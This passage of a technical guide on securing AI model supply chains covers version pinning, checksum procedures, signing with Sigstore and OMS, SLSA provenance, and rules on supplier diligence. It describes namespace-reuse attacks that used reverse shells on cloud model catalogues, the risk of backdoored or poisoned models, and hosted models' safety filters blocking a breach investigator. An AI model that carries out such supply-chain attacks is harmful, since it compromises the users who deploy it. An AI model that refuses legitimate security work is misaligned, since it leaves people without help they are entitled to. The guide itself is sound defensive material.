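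Inspecting the files can't show how a publisher protects its accounts and keys, or which incidents it hasn't disclosed. The model card may list the training data, but tests can't recover a complete list from the weights. Notice of changes is the easiest gap to fill, because a company that has pinned its version doesn't need warning of a new one. It does need to hear about serious flaws in the version it already has, and alerts for new commits or discussion posts are a rather poor substitute for a vendor that is obliged to report them.

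The company therefore has to limit the damage a bad model could do instead of relying on promises. It keeps its own copy, tests each new version before use, gives the model as few permissions as possible and knows which model it would switch to. If a publisher ignores the questions and the company can't limit the damage either, the company should find another model or pay a vendor to support this one. Some vendors support open models under contract and can promise a response time and notice of changes, but they usually know no more than anyone else about how the maker trained the model.

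Publishers may leave security questions unanswered for different reasons. A researcher who publishes models in the evenings may have no time for questionnaires. It is more worrying if a firm that sells security software to banks can't name a contact for reporting vulnerabilities.

### Version guarantees and retirement of hosted models

With a hosted model, the company does have a contract, and the most useful terms cover changes to the model. Operators commonly offer both a general name, such as the invented `chat-large-latest`, which points to whichever version the operator currently prefers, and a dated name, such as `chat-large-2026-09-01`, which is supposed to stay with one version. A system that uses the general name can change overnight without any change to its own code.

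A dated version name guarantees less than a digest does, because the operator may promise to keep the weights the same but still change safety filters, hidden instructions or the precision at which it runs the model. Customers can't check any of this directly, so the contract should specify which of these the version name covers. Customers can also send the same set of questions every day and look for sudden changes in the answers.

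Operators also retire old models. Anthropic, for example, has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. That may be enough time to replace a chat model if the company has its tests ready. Replacing a hosted embedding model is harder, because the company must embed all its documents again before the old model is retired. If the assistant used one with a limit of a million tokens a minute, embedding the company's 2.5 billion tokens of documents would take about 42 hours, which is manageable. But if the company misses the date, its search stops working, because it can no longer turn new questions into vectors that match the old ones. With downloaded weights, it could run the old model for as long as it liked.

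A buyer who receives notice of a model change still needs a chance to test the replacement. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describes a new US government purchasing clause that combines notice of model changes with access to the successor and tests run by the buyer. He recommends the same structure for private contracts but warns that private buyers shouldn't assume they have the government's bargaining power. A smaller customer can at least ask for a period in which both versions run side by side.

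### Guidance and law in December 2026

Most official advice on model suppliers is voluntary, as is CoSAI's advice on signing. NIST, the US standards institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework advises organisations to have policies for risks from third-party software and data, plan for failures in high-risk third-party systems and monitor the pre-trained models they build on. OWASP ranks the supply chain third in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications.

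In November 2023, British and American cyber security agencies and their partners in other countries published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which advises organisations to be ready to switch to an alternative if a supplier doesn't meet their security criteria. Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies have since covered the subject more fully in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations*. Both documents are useful for writing a supplier questionnaire. Following them is not a legal requirement, though a large customer may make it a contractual one.

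The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act entered into force in December 2024 and applies in stages to makers of hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning of them. Most of the remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. From then, manufacturers must also exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free and open-source ones.

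The company is a manufacturer under the Act if it sells its assistant as a software product in the EU, but not if it uses the assistant only internally. As a manufacturer, it would have to be able to explain why it trusted Northfield's models. Northfield may have no such duty if it gives its models away outside any commercial activity. The Act therefore makes the seller of the finished product responsible for reviewing suppliers, and that seller would also need this section's fallback measures.

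Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers who place new general-purpose models on the EU market, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of the training content. Makers of older models have until August 2027. The summary could answer part of the company's question about chat-7b's training data. It probably won't help with the embedding model, reranker or classifier, which are unlikely to count as general-purpose models.

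The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has introduced a contract clause for language models. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and includes some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). GSA issued it as a deviation from its normal rules, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), so the wording may change again.

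*GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), by the law firm Crowell, analyses the June draft. The draft covered contracts in which a language model processes government data, except where the model was built into a common commercial product or its use was incidental. It divided suppliers into four roles: the developer of the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it and the provider that delivers the finished service. The main contractor had to pass different duties to each. This arrangement suits a chain of paid suppliers, but it's hard to see how a contractor would pass duties to Example Lab, which has only put chat-7b on a public website.

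### Whether country of origin should count

GSA's first draft also limited contractors to "American AI Systems", which GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined as systems developed and produced in the United States. Crowell explains that by June GSA had replaced this limit with a duty to maximise the use of models that US-incorporated companies develop, manage and operate. The June draft allowed incidental foreign components, including open-source ones, if they posed no security or foreign-control risk. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected in August that the clause could exclude open-source AI.

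The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the fullest recent case for caution about Chinese models in a report published on 20 November 2026. Their committees had spent seven months examining how American companies adopt the models. The chairmen compare them to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which US telephone companies bought because it was cheap and which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. They think models will be harder to remove, because a company can adapt and rename one and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

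They also warn of growing commercial dependence. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They found that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises their recommendations, which include a sourcing standard, an AI bill of materials and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. These proposals don't change the law.

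The warning about hidden behaviour seems to me the strongest argument, because no test can rule out a backdoor. A reviewer can reasonably ask who could have put one in and who could have ordered them to. The Huawei comparison is weaker. Telephone equipment needs its maker's updates for years, but downloaded weights keep working if the maker disappears, and a new licence normally affects only later releases. The chairmen also cite attacks on South Korean banks by someone using a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. This example concerns what attackers can do with open models and doesn't show that a bank takes a risk by running one. The banks could not have prevented the attacks by choosing a different supplier for their own systems.

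The opposing view is that a company should judge the files and how it uses them. Hugging Face's response to its own breach is a good example. Safety filters on American hosted models blocked its requests to analyse the attacker's commands because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. The model's maker, Zhipu, is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. Using a hosted model from a friendlier country would have meant sending the same data to an outside provider.

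Airbnb also runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US-based infrastructure, where one assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, Bot Mutiny reports. If Airbnb used Alibaba's hosted service instead, its customers' messages would go to Alibaba. A rule based only on the model's country of origin would not distinguish between these two arrangements.

Nationality is also a crude guide to a publisher's habits. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says Chinese open-weight models come from a wide range of organisations with different commercial strategies. A particular model's origin can also be hard to establish, because few publishers record which model theirs was derived from. An American company's name on a model page is no protection by itself, as the fake OpenAI repository showed.

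Companies that sell to the US government may have to track where their models come from, and others have a practical reason to do so. In July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. A company that knows which of its models a ban would affect, and has tested a replacement for each, can wait to see what the government decides.

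For everyone else, a model's origin is best treated as one reason to check it more thoroughly or give it less to do. Suppose Northfield's reranker came from a publisher that a foreign government could pressure. On a server with no internet connection, the reranker can't send documents abroad, and it only outputs a score for each passage. It could still rank certain passages so low that nobody sees them, which would matter much more to a newspaper searching its archive than to a company looking up its holiday policy. Northfield would need a much stronger case for using the same publisher's language model with permission to send email and change files.

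## Pinning versions and verifying checksums

A company that has reviewed Northfield and approved its embedding model still has to make sure its servers load the files it approved. The name `northfield/embed-base` doesn't guarantee this, because on its own it leads to the newest commit in the Hugging Face repository. Each commit records all the repository's files at one moment. As Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains, a program that asks for the latest file gets the new one if the publisher has updated it, even when the old one is already on disk. Two servers that start a week apart can therefore run different models from the same line of code.

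Version labels help less than they seem to. A branch name such as `main` moves with every upload. A tag such as `v1.0` looks permanent, but a publisher can delete it and attach it to another commit, using commands listed in Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*. The safe reference is the commit's own identifier, 40 hexadecimal digits that the hub's version-control system, git, computes from the files and their history. In Python, the pin is one extra argument, shortened here:

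```
AutoModel.from_pretrained("northfield/embed-base", revision="7e19b4c...")
```

### When an account name changes hands

A model's files can change, and so can the owner of the account name it is published under. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, a study for Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. They describe two ways an attacker could exploit this.

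Suppose Northfield closes its account. Requests for its models now fail with error 404, so the assistant can't download its embedding model, and somebody will probably investigate. But if an attacker registers `northfield` and uploads a model called `embed-base`, downloads start working again, and the investigator may conclude that the hub had a temporary fault.

In the other case, another firm buys Northfield, moves the models to its own account and deletes Northfield's. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new address (code 307), so the assistant keeps working and nobody has a reason to edit its code. If an attacker then registers the old name and uploads a model under the same title, the attacker's repository takes priority over the redirect. The assistant's next download fetches the attacker's files, with no interruption to serve as a warning.

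Saraf and Balassiano tested this on the model catalogues of two cloud companies. In Google's Vertex AI, they found several Hugging Face models that Google still listed as verified even though their authors had deleted their accounts. "Verified" meant only that Google had checked that the model could be deployed. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they got a command line inside the container running the model, but the container had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

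The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers obtained the permissions of the endpoint running the model, which gave them an initial foothold in the customer's Azure environment. They removed the hostile code from both repositories after the demonstrations. Kaggle, Google's data science site, also offered several models with reusable names. On GitHub, the researchers found thousands of open-source projects, some well known, that referred to such models. The names appeared in default settings, example notebooks and ordinary loading code.

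Google, which learned of the problem in February 2025, now scans its catalogue daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano report no other platform fix and warn that the underlying risk remains. A daily scan can also miss a deleted account if an attacker re-registers its name within hours.

They advise users to pin commits, keep copies of important models in trusted storage and search code for names that someone could re-register. Pinning works well against re-registered names because the attacker's new repository doesn't contain the pinned commit, so the download fails instead of bringing in different files. If the attacker restores the commit by uploading the old history, users get the original files.

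### How often developers pin

In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel found 1,668 repositories that use Transformers among the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub. They searched the code for calls that load something from Hugging Face without a commit hash. They counted calls that gave only a branch or tag name as unpinned.

| Rating | Repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,618 | 97.0% |
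| Partially safe | 48 | 2.9% |
| Safe | 2 | 0.1% |

The three counts add up to 1,668. The survey's headline figure of 99% doesn't match the unsafe group's share or the 99.9% share of the unsafe and partially safe groups combined, but the difference hardly matters. The problem appeared in 15,320 files, or about nine per repository.

These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. The survey examined code without running it, so it could have counted a pin as missing when the program reads the commit hash from a settings file. Some of the files may also be tests or examples that no production system uses. Still, Yasmin and colleagues found that only 12% of the projects they studied gave a version for any model, so missing pins do seem to be common.

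Hinds and Kammel note that calls that fetch a model, a tokenizer, a dataset or a single file each need their own pin. Their sample code loads a model and a tokenizer from the same repository with two different commit hashes. The hashes are only placeholders, but anyone who copied the pattern could pair a model with a tokenizer from another version. When both come from one repository, they should normally have the same commit. Hinds and Kammel also wrote a Bandit check for missing pins. Bandit is a free security scanner for Python code that a company can run on every change.

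### The procedure

A pin tells the hub which version to send. To check what arrived, and what is still on the disk six months later, the company needs its own list of digests. For each model, an engineer can work through these steps:

1. Choose a commit, read what changed in it and copy the full identifier.
2. Download the repository at that commit to an empty folder, without loading the model.
3. Compute the SHA-256 digest of every file, including the small ones.
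4. Compare the digests with values obtained by a separate route.
5. Store the list where the model servers can read it but not change it.
6. Compute the digests again before a server loads the model, and compare them with the list.

On Linux, most of this takes a few commands:

```
hf download northfield/embed-base --revision 7e19b4c... --local-dir embed-base
rm -r embed-base/.cache
cd embed-base
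find . -type f -exec sha256sum {} + > ../embed-base.sha256
sha256sum --check --quiet ../embed-base.sha256
```

The second line deletes the download tool's own records. The last line is the check to repeat before loading.

`sha256sum` checks only the files on its list, so it misses any others in the folder. Suppose the company approved a model in pickle format. Transformers normally looks for a safetensors file first, so an attacker who adds one to the folder could make it load different weights while every listed digest still matches. The check should also fail if the folder contains a file that isn't on the list.

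### What Hugging Face's tools check

For an ordinary web download, Hugging Face's Python library checks that the file has the expected size. In *OSError*, on the model's discussion page, superbigtree reported that a download of Llama 3.1 stopped with an error because only 1.3 of a file's 4.8 gigabytes had arrived. The disk was full. A size check is good at catching such accidents, but a tampered file of the right length passes.

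Once a file is in the local cache, the library checks even less. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, the library finds the commit, looks for the file's path under it and uses the file if the path exists. None of these steps computes a digest. Large files in the cache are named by their SHA-256 digest, which makes a manual check easy, but someone who can replace a file can usually rename it to match.

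Smaller files, which often include the configuration and any Python code, are named by SHA-1, an older hash function that Git's commit identifiers on the hub also use. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. The known attacks require preparing both files in advance, so an outsider can't use them to forge an existing commit, but the weakness is a good reason to record SHA-256 digests for the small files too.

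The command `hf cache verify` computes checksums. According to hanouticelina (2025), the developer who proposed it, the command gets the hub's list of files for a revision and compares each local file with its checksum there. It can check the cache or an ordinary folder. It only warns about missing or extra files unless the user adds `--fail-on-missing-files` and `--fail-on-extra-files`. Users have to remember to run it, and they also have to specify the commit because it compares against `main` by default.

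The larger limitation is that the checksums come from the hub. If an intruder has changed both a file and its checksum on the hub, the command still reports that everything matches.

### Why the comparison needs a separate route

A digest is only as trustworthy as its source. If an attacker takes over Northfield's account and publishes a backdoored embedding model with its correct digest, a match proves only that the user has an intact copy of the attacker's file.

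The same thing can happen without an attacker. In the forum thread *Out-00136.safetensors seems to be corrupted with only 16bytes*, a user noticed that one weight file was far too small and ruled out a failed download. Another participant found that the hub held a 16-byte file and had correctly recorded that file's size and SHA-256 digest. Every checksum comparison would therefore succeed, even though 16 bytes can't hold useful weights.

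A separate route is one that the same attacker would need a second break-in to control. Northfield might publish the digests on its own website, which has different passwords from its hub account, or email them to customers. A partner company that downloaded the same commit months ago could supply the digests of its copy. A signed manifest is better still if the signing key is stored apart from the hub account. Downloading the file again from another office is a weak substitute because it would reveal tampering on the first office's network but not on the hub.

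There may be no separate way to confirm the digests for files from a publisher like Fastquants. In that case, the company can only record the digests from its first download and use them as the reference. Later checks will show whether the file has changed since then, but not whether the first download was genuine. The inventory should record where each digest came from, so that nobody mistakes a first-download value for a confirmed one.

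### What hashing costs

A language model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. One process that hashes 1.5 gigabytes a second takes about 93 seconds to hash the whole model. Eight such processes in parallel take about 12 seconds, but only if the storage can deliver 12 gigabytes a second. Hashing takes at least 70 seconds if the disk delivers 2 gigabytes a second, however many processors the server has.

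Hashing in parallel also requires several files, because each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the one before. Publishers usually split weights of this size into many files, which eight processes can divide among themselves. A GGUF copy often comes as one file, so additional processes wouldn't help. A 4-bit version of the same model, at 40 gigabytes, would take a single process about 27 seconds.

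For the document-search assistant, the delay is negligible, because checking its 4-bit copy of chat-7b, about 4 gigabytes, takes under three seconds. The delay is more noticeable for a company that starts large GPU servers on demand. At 93 seconds per start, a hundred starts a day add more than two and a half hours of paid server time, and users wait longer whenever demand rises.

### Merkle trees and Sentry

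A Merkle tree lets a program hash one large file in parallel. The program cuts the file into blocks and computes a digest for each one separately. It then hashes the digests together in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one digest, the root, is left. With four blocks A, B, C and D, it hashes the digests of A and B together, does the same for C and D, and hashes the two results into the root. Any change to a block changes the root. If only C changes, the program recomputes only C's digest, the combined digest of C and D, and the root.

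Hugging Face's storage system, Xet, uses such a tree. *XET* (Denis, 2026) specifies that the system cuts files into chunks of about 64 kilobytes, hashes each chunk with BLAKE3 and combines the results. Hugging Face's *Upload Protocol* lists integrity checking and avoiding duplicate storage as purposes of these hashes. But the hash that Xet computes for a file is not the file's SHA-256 digest, so the two will not match even when the file is intact.

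Gan and Ghodsi use the same idea in Sentry, a system that hashes a model's weights on the graphics processor after they have reached the processor's memory. Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, which would be about 17 million for the 140-gigabyte model, and thousands of threads hash the blocks in parallel. Gan and Ghodsi want systems to check a model every time it is loaded.

Sentry's fastest design, running on an Nvidia RTX A6000, was in most settings 11 to 269 times as fast as ordinary Sigstore signing, which hashed the model using Python's standard library on a 64-core AMD Threadripper. The 269-fold speedup was for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a hash function that the processor has no special instructions for. With SHA-256, which modern processors do accelerate, Sentry's designs were 1.1 to 30 times as fast as the baseline on the same card. On the A100, a larger data-centre card,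 the speedup reached 52 times for GPT2-XL.

The baseline is realistic because many people hash files sequentially, but this leaves most of the 64 cores idle. Eight or more parallel processes would have narrowed the gap. GPT2-XL, the largest model in the tests, has 1.6 billion parameters, so the results provide little direct evidence about a model more than 40 times that size.

Sentry's main security advantage is that it checks the copy of the weights the system will use, which leaves no time to swap the file between the check and the load. But the check happens only after the weights reach the graphics processor, so if they came from a pickle file, any hostile code in it has already run. Sentry's model check also covers only the weights, so the tokenizer, chat template and Python code still need ordinary file digests.

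### How pinned models still go wrong

It is easy to pin a model's weights but leave its Python code unpinned. For some models, Transformers loads the weights from one repository and the code from another. The `revision` argument then pins only the weights, and Transformers uses the newest commit of the code unless the programmer also sets `code_revision`. If the programmer has allowed remote code, whoever controls the code repository can run a program on the server without changing any pinned file.

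A pinned file can also trigger an unpinned download. For example, an adapter is a small set of weights that modifies a larger base model, and its configuration file gives the base model's name. If that file doesn't specify a commit, the library may fetch a pinned 50-megabyte adapter and then the latest version of a 14-gigabyte base model. Setting the environment variable `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` stops Hugging Face's library from contacting the hub, so an unexpected download becomes an error. Other libraries may fetch files differently, and blocking outgoing connections stops those downloads too.

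Files in the cache can change after the check. Several applications on a server often share one cache folder, and an attacker who takes over any application with write access to it can replace the models that the others load. Sharing a cache can also unexpectedly change the version that a program gets when it loads a model by branch name. When one application downloads the latest version, the library updates the cache's record of which commit `main` refers to, and another application working offline will then load the new version. The company can avoid both problems by giving the servers read-only access to the approved files and using full commit hashes.

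Pinning blocks fixes as well as attacks. If Northfield finds that its tokenizer drops accented letters and uploads a corrected file, a pinned assistant keeps using the faulty one until someone changes the pin. Someone therefore has to review new commits regularly, perhaps monthly, and immediately after a security notice. The list of digests makes this quicker. Many commits only correct the model card, and if every other file's digest is unchanged, there is nothing to test. If only the tokenizer's digest has changed, the engineer knows to check the tokenizer first and that the company may have to embed its 5 million passages again.

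A pinned commit may also disappear if the publisher deletes the repository or rewrites its history, and a new server that tries to download that version then gets an error. The company avoids this by keeping the files and their digests in its internal registry from the day it approves them.

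## Verifying signatures and provenance claims

A company that keeps a list of its approved models' digests can tell when a file has changed. But the digests don't show who released a model, and anyone who can edit the list can make a bad file pass. A signature deals with both problems if the company knows whose signature to expect.

The main format for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). OpenSSF is a Linux Foundation group that works on open-source security. Engineers from Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer led the work on OMS. Publishers can use OMS with Sigstore, which Meiklejohn and colleagues explored for models, or with ordinary keys and certificates.

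### Signing a three-file model

Suppose Northfield wants to sign its reranker, which consists of a configuration file, a weight file and a tokenizer. With Sigstore's free `model_signing` program, this takes one command:

```
model_signing sign rerank-base --signature rerank-base.sig
```

The program then works through five steps:

1. It computes the SHA-256 digest of each file.
2. It lists the file names and digests in a manifest, and hashes the digests together into one root digest for the whole model.
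3. It writes the manifest as an in-toto statement. In-toto is a standard layout for claims about software, with a subject (the artifact) and a predicate (the claim about it).
4. It signs the statement and puts statement and signature in an envelope. The envelope format is DSSE, short for Dead Simple Signing Envelope. The signature also covers a label for the type of content, so nobody can pass off a signature on one kind of message as a signature on another.
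5. It saves the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, together with the material a user needs to check the signature.

The bundle is a small JSON file. Northfield's might look like this, with the long values cut short:

```
{
  "mediaType": "application/vnd.dev.sigstore.bundle.v0.3+json",
  "verificationMaterial": {
    "certificate": { "rawBytes": "MIIC0z..." },
    "tlogEntries": [{ "logIndex": "1840...", "inclusionProof": {...} }]
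  },
  "dsseEnvelope": {
    "payloadType": "application/vnd.in-toto+json",
    "payload": "ewogICJfdHlwZSI6...",
    "signatures": [{ "sig": "MEUCIQ..." }]
  }
}
```

The payload is the in-toto statement in base64, an encoding that turns any data into plain characters. Decoded, it contains the manifest:

```
{
  "_type": ".../Statement/v1",
  "subject": [{ "name": "rerank-base",
                "digest": { "sha256": "c41d77e0..." } }],
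  "predicateType": ".../signature/v1.0",
  "predicate": {
    "serialization": { "method": "files", "hash_type": "sha256",
                       "ignore_paths": [".git", ".gitattributes"] },
    "resources": [
      { "name": "config.json",       "digest": "a90f3b12..." },
      { "name": "model.safetensors", "digest": "5d2e86c7..." },
      { "name": "tokenizer.json",    "digest": "f17b04aa..." }
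    ]
  }
}
```

The digest under `subject` is the root digest. Programmers who read bundles directly should look at a current one, because the introduction to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes a different layout, in which each file is a separate subject.

The signature covers the files as a set because they have to work together. If Northfield signed each file separately, someone could combine the tokenizer from May with the weights from June and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as a reason not to sign files one by one. Signing the whole release also stops the attack in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, which changes the files around the weights but not the weights themselves. Since the manifest still has a digest for each file, a user who needs only the safetensors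 copy of a model can skip the pickle copy.

### Checking the signature

The company downloads the model and the bundle, then runs the steps in reverse:

```
model_signing verify rerank-base --signature rerank-base.sig \
  --identity release@northfield.example --identity_provider "$PROVIDER"
```

The program reads the bundle, checks that the certificate names the expected identity and provider, and checks the signature on the statement. It then hashes the files on disk, using the settings under `serialization`, and compares the results with the signed list. *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* (Li, 2025) lists comparing the root digest as the last step. When Red Hat tried this on a small Granite model from IBM, verification succeeded at first, then failed with a "Signature mismatch" after the tester deleted the configuration file.

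CoSAI advises users to verify a model right after download and, ideally, again just before loading it. For a large model, hashing takes up nearly all of the verification time, so checking a signature takes little longer than checking a plain checksum.

### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

The kind of key that the publisher, Northfield, uses affects how users learn that the key is Northfield's and what happens if somebody steals it, but the arithmetic of the signature is the same.

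| Method | What the publisher needs | What the user needs | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | A private key that stays secret for years | The public key, from somewhere other than the hub | Sign any model, unnoticed, until users stop trusting the key |
| Organisational certificate | A private key, and a certificate from the company's own authority or a commercial one | The authority's root certificate | The same, until the certificate expires or users learn that the authority has revoked it |
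| Sigstore | An account with an identity provider, and access to Sigstore's services | The exact identity and provider, and Sigstore's own public keys | Sign as that identity while in control of the account, with each signature in a public log |

A long-lived key is the simplest option to set up, and it works without an internet connection. But if an employee copies the key file, nothing records the copying, and the thief can sign models on any computer. Northfield would then have to make a new key, sign its old models again and get the new public key to every user. Publishers can reduce the risk by keeping the key in a hardware device that signs without releasing it, and `model_signing` supports such devices. An intruder could still use the device to sign models, but couldn't take the key.

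A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named organisation. Users hold one root certificate from the certificate authority, so Northfield can change its keys without contacting every user. The authority is the weak point, since anyone who takes it over can issue certificates in Northfield's name. Revoking a certificate protects only users whose software checks for revocation.

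NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes how to verify a model's signature using a certificate downloaded from NGC, the company's model catalogue, which also supplies the model and the signature. An attacker who controlled NGC could replace all three. A company using these models should therefore keep its own copy of the certificate and investigate if the one on NGC changes.

In Sigstore's "keyless" signing, the program makes a new key for each signature and discards it afterwards. The publisher logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties the key to that account for about ten minutes. The program signs the model, and Rekor, a public append-only log, records the event. The signature bundle includes proof of the log entry. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still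 check the signature years later because this proof shows that the signing happened while the certificate was valid.

A thief therefore has to take over the account, which Northfield can detect by checking the log. Suppose it released two models in November, but the log shows three signatures under its name for that month. Northfield would then need to investigate the third. It can catch an employee who signs a model without permission in the same way. But the log doesn't prevent bad signatures, and it only helps if someone checks it. In October 2025, Sigstore was still developing a monitor to check it automatically.

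The identity can also belong to an automated process. For GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts when code changes, the identity consists of the repository, the script's file name and the branch. This suits releases better than an employee's email address because a stolen email password is no longer enough to sign as Northfield, although anyone who can change the release script can still sign.

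Anyone can see in the public log who signed something and when, so companies that don't want to reveal their internal models can run a private Sigstore. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, recommends keys or certificates for servers without internet access, because checking a Sigstore signature normally involves contacting its public services.

Sigstore's developers recommend their own method as the default for all machine-learning projects. They are probably right for a small publisher like Northfield, since few small teams can keep a key safe for years. A company that already runs a certificate authority may find it easier to use that authority for its internal signatures.

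### What the signer claims

With an OMS signature, Northfield claims only that it released these exact files. CoSAI calls this an integrity claim, and publishers can also sign provenance and property claims. Users can check part of each kind of claim but have to take the rest on trust.

| Claim | Example | What the user can check | What the user takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | "rerank-base has this digest" | The digest of the downloaded files | That Northfield signed the files it meant to sign |
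| Provenance | "We trained rerank-base on these datasets with this code" | The digests of any inputs that are public | That the record is accurate and leaves nothing out |
| Property | "rerank-base puts the right passage first in 84% of test questions" | The score, if the test is public | That the test resembles the company's own questions and was not in the training data |

CoSAI also describes three maturity levels for organisations that adopt signing. At level 1, basic artifact integrity, a publisher signs each model as a sealed object. Northfield's bundle is an example.

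At level 2, signature chaining and lineage, signatures also connect a model to its dependencies. Example Lab might sign chat-7b together with a reference to the signed base model that chat-7b was built from. A user could then trace the model's ancestry by digest, which is much more reliable than a name on a model card.

Level 3 adds structured attestations about training, properties and compliance that a program can check against a company's rules. Mikhalev (2026) demonstrates this kind of check in *AI-BOM at Admission*. He set up a server cluster to read each model's signed bill of materials before running the model, and the cluster blocked a validly signed model because of its licence.

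The levels describe how much signed information there is and what a company can do with it, not how safe a model is. A publisher could release a backdoored model with complete level 3 paperwork. The chain also breaks at the first supplier who doesn't sign. If Fastquants signs nothing, Example Lab's records don't cover the file that the document-search assistant loads. CoSAI expects such mixtures of signed and unsigned links to be common, and advises companies to keep whatever partial checks they can.

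### What a build record adds

A plain signature on a file carries very little information. SLSA's *Software attestations* notes that the signer and user have to agree beforehand on what it means. Northfield's signature, for example, could mean "we made this" or "this passed our review". An attestation states the claim explicitly, and the same key can be used to sign many different claims.

SLSA (pronounced "salsa") stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. It is a set of industry guidelines, and it includes a standard record of how someone built a piece of software. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the record covers the builder's identity, the build instructions, parameters, environment variables and the digests of dependencies. For a model, "build" mostly means "train". Part of Northfield's record might look like this:

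```
"buildDefinition": {
  "externalParameters": { "workflow": "train-reranker", "epochs": 3 },
  "resolvedDependencies": [
    { "name": "training-code",   "digest": { "gitCommit": "3fe81c0..." } },
    { "name": "search-pairs-v4", "digest": { "sha256": "77b2d9a1..." } },
    { "name": "base-encoder",    "digest": { "sha256": "e05c4f38..." } }
  ]
},
"runDetails": { "builder": { "id": "northfield-training-cluster" } }
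```

If someone discovers that an attacker poisoned the dataset `search-pairs-v4`, a company that stores provenance records can search them for the dataset's digest and find every affected model within minutes. A company with only OMS signatures would have to ask its models' publishers and wait for replies.

If the training script writes a model's provenance record, anyone who can tamper with the script can also falsify the record. SLSA's build levels address this risk. Level 1 requires only that a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs the record. At level 3, the service also keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps. Version 1.2 of SLSA added a separate track for how an organisation controls changes to its source code.

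These SLSA levels are harder to reach for models than for ordinary software. A companion project to Sigstore generates SLSA records for models on GitHub Actions or Google Cloud, but large training runs usually take weeks on the publisher's own machines. A publisher could upload the finished weights to GitHub, package them there and get a valid SLSA record that covers only the packaging. Readers should therefore check whether a record's inputs are datasets and training code or a file of finished weights.

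*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a fuller list of what publishers should sign. The training claims cover the data, code, software environment, main training settings, type of processor, and the logs and outputs of the run. The release claims cover the model's identity and file format, whether it comes with its own code, scan results, basic tests and the permissions it needs. The list makes a good checklist for a supplier contract. Under the proposal, publishers would record some items, such as the training settings, only as hashes. This keeps the items confidential, but users can't check them unless the publisher later reveals the originals. The work is a position paper with an evaluation planned but no results yet.

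### A signed test result is still only a statement

Suppose Gatehouse signs an attestation that its classifier, `injection-check`, catches 98% of prompt injections. As with Example Lab's test score, the signature doesn't show that the figure is correct.

The figure may also be correct but not apply at the cut-off score the company uses. Gatehouse might have measured it at 0.5, while the document-search assistant uses 0.9. If 980 of 1,000 test attacks score above 0.5 but only 910 score above 0.9, the company catches 91% of the attacks and misses 90 instead of 20. A useful attestation therefore has to identify the test set and the cut-off as well as the model.

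According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), signed records are strong evidence of what an artifact is and how it was produced, but they should not automatically be treated as proof that a system is safe or meets a requirement.

The best way to check a property claim is to run the test again. If Gatehouse publishes the test set, this may take an afternoon for a small classifier. Otherwise, an outside laboratory can run the test and sign its own attestation, so the company no longer depends only on the seller's word, though it still has to trust the laboratory.

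Stronger technical evidence is available for some provenance claims. Some processors can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs, and Kliukovkin mentions a research system called Atlas that combines such hardware with public logs to cover a model's whole lifecycle. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that combines provenance records, which establish which datasets a publisher was allowed to use, with cryptographic proofs of which data batches and updates went into the training. This would make it much harder for a publisher to lie about a training run. However, a proof that Northfield used a certain dataset does not show that the dataset is free of poisoned data.

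### Who signs, and who checks

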